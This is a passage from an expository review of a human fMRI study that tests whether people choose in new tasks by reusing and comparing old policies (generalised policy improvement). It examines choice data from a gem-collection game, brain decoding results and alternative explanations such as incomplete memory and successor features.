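| (2, −1, −1) | 80 | −90 | 90 | −100 |
| (−1, 1, 1) | 40 | 180 | 50 | 160 |
| (1, −1, 1) | 180 | 200 | 30 | −120 |
| (1, 1, −1) | 60 | −20 | 250 | 240 |

In every row, the most profitable city was a poor choice in training. A model-based learner would therefore switch to cities 2 and 3. Someone who compares only the two old policies would choose city 1 in the first and third rows and city 4 in the others. A model-free learner would keep visiting cities 1 and 4, whichever was better at the new prices.

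By the start of the test trials, participants were making the best training choice about 93% of the time. On the test trials, they chose one of the two old cities 68.8% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice. They chose the better old city on 63.7% of all test trials, or about 93% of the trials on which they reused an old policy. This preference for the better old policy rules out the model-free learner.

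Reuse was never the best choice in this test, but the best choice earned only a little more. Always choosing the better old city would earn 165 points per trial on average, compared with 180 for always choosing the best city and 77 for choosing at random. Participants earned 147. Hall-McMaster and colleagues acknowledge that the best city was worth only 10 to 20 points more than the better old one, and that people might evaluate all the options more evenly if there were more to gain.

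### What the GPI model assumes

The model that fits these choices considers fewer actions than the GPI rule for artificial agents, which considers every available action under each base policy. In the gem game, nothing happens after the choice of city, so a city has the same value under every policy. The full rule would therefore compare all four cities and pick the best, as a model-based learner would. The base policies would tie, as they do at the last step of the apple and berry problem.

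Hall-McMaster and colleagues similarly note that their model predicts the same choices as model-based planning if it includes all the policies people tried in training. To get a different prediction, they restrict it to the policies that were best on some training task. The test can therefore show that people favour options that used to be best and choose sensibly between them, but not that they look for a new first action that would be worthwhile if they then followed an old policy, which is how a GPI agent can depart from its winning policy.

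The model of the gem game assumes that a person who reuses a policy does exactly what that policy would do. If we assume the same of a GPI agent, matching its actions to a base policy can identify the wrong winner, as it does at the start of the apple and berry problem.

### The task on which people split evenly

At prices of (1, 1, −1), participants chose city 4, the better old city, on 40% of trials and city 3, the best city, on 42%. On the other three test tasks, they chose the better old city significantly more often than any alternative.

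The size of the reward doesn't explain the difference. City 3 is also the best choice at (2, −1, −1), again by 10 points, but the overall choice shares imply that participants chose it there on at most about 22% of trials.

Hall-McMaster and colleagues point to the similarity between test and training prices. The first two gems had prices of opposite sign in all the training tasks and in three of the test tasks, but both prices were positive in the test task (1, 1, −1). On the other three test tasks, someone could pick the better old city without comparing any values, by repeating what had worked for the most similar training prices. At (1, 1, −1), this strategy would send people to cities 1 and 4 equally often, because the training prices (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0) are equally close. People actually chose city 4 on 40% of trials and city 1 on at most 18%, so they must have used some knowledge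 of what the cities contained.

A universal value function approximator matches people's choices better. Hall-McMaster and colleagues derived its predictions after seeing the data and found that they resembled people's choices, including the split. They also report that Tomov and colleagues saw signs of this strategy in a minority of participants, in an experiment where the test weights were less like the training weights.

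There may be a simpler explanation for the split. The third gem had a price of zero in every training task, so participants had little reason to learn how many of them each city had. Suppose a person knows the numbers of the first two gems in all four cities and ignores the third. At (2, −1, −1), this person would value city 1 at 190 and the next best city at 130. City 1 would also win at (1, −1, 1), and city 4 would win at (−1, 1, 1). At (1, 1, −1), city 3 would be worth 290, city 4 260, and the others 170. These values match people's choices, including the near-tie, without requiring a list of old policies. A value function trained on the same tasks also lacks information about the third gem, which may be why its predictions fit.

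Hall-McMaster and colleagues accept that their experiment can't distinguish GPI from planning with an incomplete or noisy memory of the environment. Participants visited each of cities 2 and 3 on only about 6% of training trials, or around three times per block. After the scan, they estimated the gem numbers for the final block, and those with larger errors for cities 2 and 3 had reused old policies more often (a rank correlation of 0.49). But the average error did not differ significantly between cities, although it should have if people remembered only the two good ones.

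The researchers averaged these errors over all three gems. The data are public, so anyone could check whether people were worse at estimating the gem that had no price in training. A new experiment could also give all three gems a price during training.

### Old policies in brain activity

If people compare old policies, those policies should be active in the brain before the choice. Hall-McMaster and colleagues tested this with decoders, statistical models that estimate from brain activity which of several things a person is seeing or thinking about. They trained the decoders to tell the four cities apart, using activity from 4 to 6 seconds after the feedback on training trials. They then applied the decoders to the test trials and averaged the results over about 10 seconds. With four cities, chance accuracy was 25%.

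| Brain region | Evidence for the better old city | Lead over the best city |
|---|---|---|
| Occipitotemporal cortex | 28.1% | 4.1 points |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | 25.9% | 1.6 points |
| Orbitofrontal cortex | 25.4% (not significant) | 1.0 point |
| Medial temporal lobe | 25.2% (not significant) | 0.5 points (not significant) |

Occipitotemporal cortex processes what people see, and dorsolateral prefrontal cortex is involved in choosing actions to suit the situation. The effects were small but consistent across participants. Occipitotemporal cortex also showed evidence for the worse old city, but only in parts of the trial. The average of this evidence over the whole trial was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

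The decoders could have picked up the choice itself, since people look at the city they are about to select. When the researchers left out trials on which participants chose the decoded city, they could still detect both old cities in occipitotemporal cortex, but neither in prefrontal cortex. The prefrontal result may therefore reflect the choice participants made rather than the options they were considering.

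Timing provides further evidence that people recalled the old cities. On training trials, the chosen city became detectable in occipitotemporal cortex 3.75 seconds after the four options appeared. On test trials, the old cities were already detectable there when the options appeared. Because the fMRI signal lags behind brain activity by several seconds, people must have begun thinking about these cities after seeing only the prices. Participants whose occipitotemporal cortex showed stronger evidence of the better old city also reused it more often (rank correlation 0.45).

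### Why decoding does not show a comparison

These results show that people bring old solutions to mind, but not that they calculate what each would earn and pick the higher figure. The decoders identify cities, and cities 1 and 4 were both familiar and often rewarded. People may notice such cities more readily in any new situation, and Hall-McMaster and colleagues suggest that this contributed to the signal after the options appeared. Familiarity can't easily explain why the evidence in occipitotemporal cortex was stronger for the better old city than for the worse one. But people also chose the better one far more often, so part of that difference could come from the choice.

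The researchers use the brain data to argue against the universal value function. At (1, 1, −1), this function gives cities 3 and 4 similar values, so both should be about equally active. In occipitotemporal cortex, they found evidence for city 4 but none for city 3. But participants chose city 3 on 42% of these trials. A decoder that misses a city people chose so often could easily miss one they only considered, so its failure to detect a city is weak evidence against any model.

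Checking whether people compare the policies' values would take a more specific test. The margin between the two old policies is 120 points at (−1, 1, 1), 300 at (1, −1, 1) and 180 on the other two tasks. If people compare noisy estimates of these values, they should choose the worse old city most often where the margin is 120 and least often where it is 300. The difference in decoding evidence might follow the same order. Four tasks are too few for a firm conclusion, and Hall-McMaster and colleagues did not design the experiment to measure value signals. A new experiment could vary the margin systematically.

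GPI with successor features requires people to retrieve the predicted features of each old policy, meaning how many gems they would get under it, so the researchers looked for these numbers in brain activity during test trials. They used separate decoders trained on a memory task with the 12 gem numbers. Evidence for the relevant numbers was not reliably above the chance level of 8.3% in any of the four regions, and the highest figure was 8.7%, in occipitotemporal cortex.

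This doesn't rule out predicted features. The researchers expected to find them in two regions, but in one of these, the medial temporal lobe, they could not decode the numbers even in the memory task. The brain may also represent a number differently in the two tasks. And each set of test prices appeared five times per block, so people may have worked out the answer once and remembered it. Still, these scans provide no evidence for the part of the theory that would connect an old policy to its candidate value.

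### Evidence for stored predictions

Better evidence that people store predictions comes from a 2017 study by Ida Momennejad and others, which Carvalho and colleagues review. Participants learned two sequences of states, one leading to $10 and the other to $1. They then relearned only the second half of each sequence, after either the rewards at the two ends had swapped or the routes had changed so that each sequence ended where the other used to. In both cases, the starting point that had been worse was now better.

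A planner would adapt equally well to new rewards and new routes, while a model-free learner would adapt to neither. Someone who has stored which end each starting point leads to can adapt to new rewards but not to new routes. Participants adapted to both but did significantly better with new rewards, which suggests that they combined planning with stored predictions. Like these stored predictions, a GPI agent's successor features don't adapt to new routes.

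The experimenter's list of old policies may also be incomplete. *Preemptive Solving of Future Problems* (2025) proposes that people use their experience of one task to work out, in imagination, how they would do other tasks available at the time. In a small grid world, this model predicted people's behavior on those other tasks better than standard planning or predictive representations did, even when people didn't know they would face those tasks. If the proposal is right, a person in the gem game may have worked out a policy that was never the best one in training. An experimenter who counts only trained policies would mistake its reuse for planning.

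Hall-McMaster and colleagues recommend tasks with several steps. A person who plans, even from partial knowledge, should be able to report what each state along an old route contains, while a person who stores only successor features would know the route's totals but not where each item came from. The apple and berry problem could add a test of the full GPI rule. After training only on apples, a person who takes path B at weights of (0.3, 0.7) makes a choice that neither the apple policy nor a fully informed planner would make. The experimenter would still have to rule out planning from incomplete knowledge, for instance by checking that the person knows about the berries at the end of path A.
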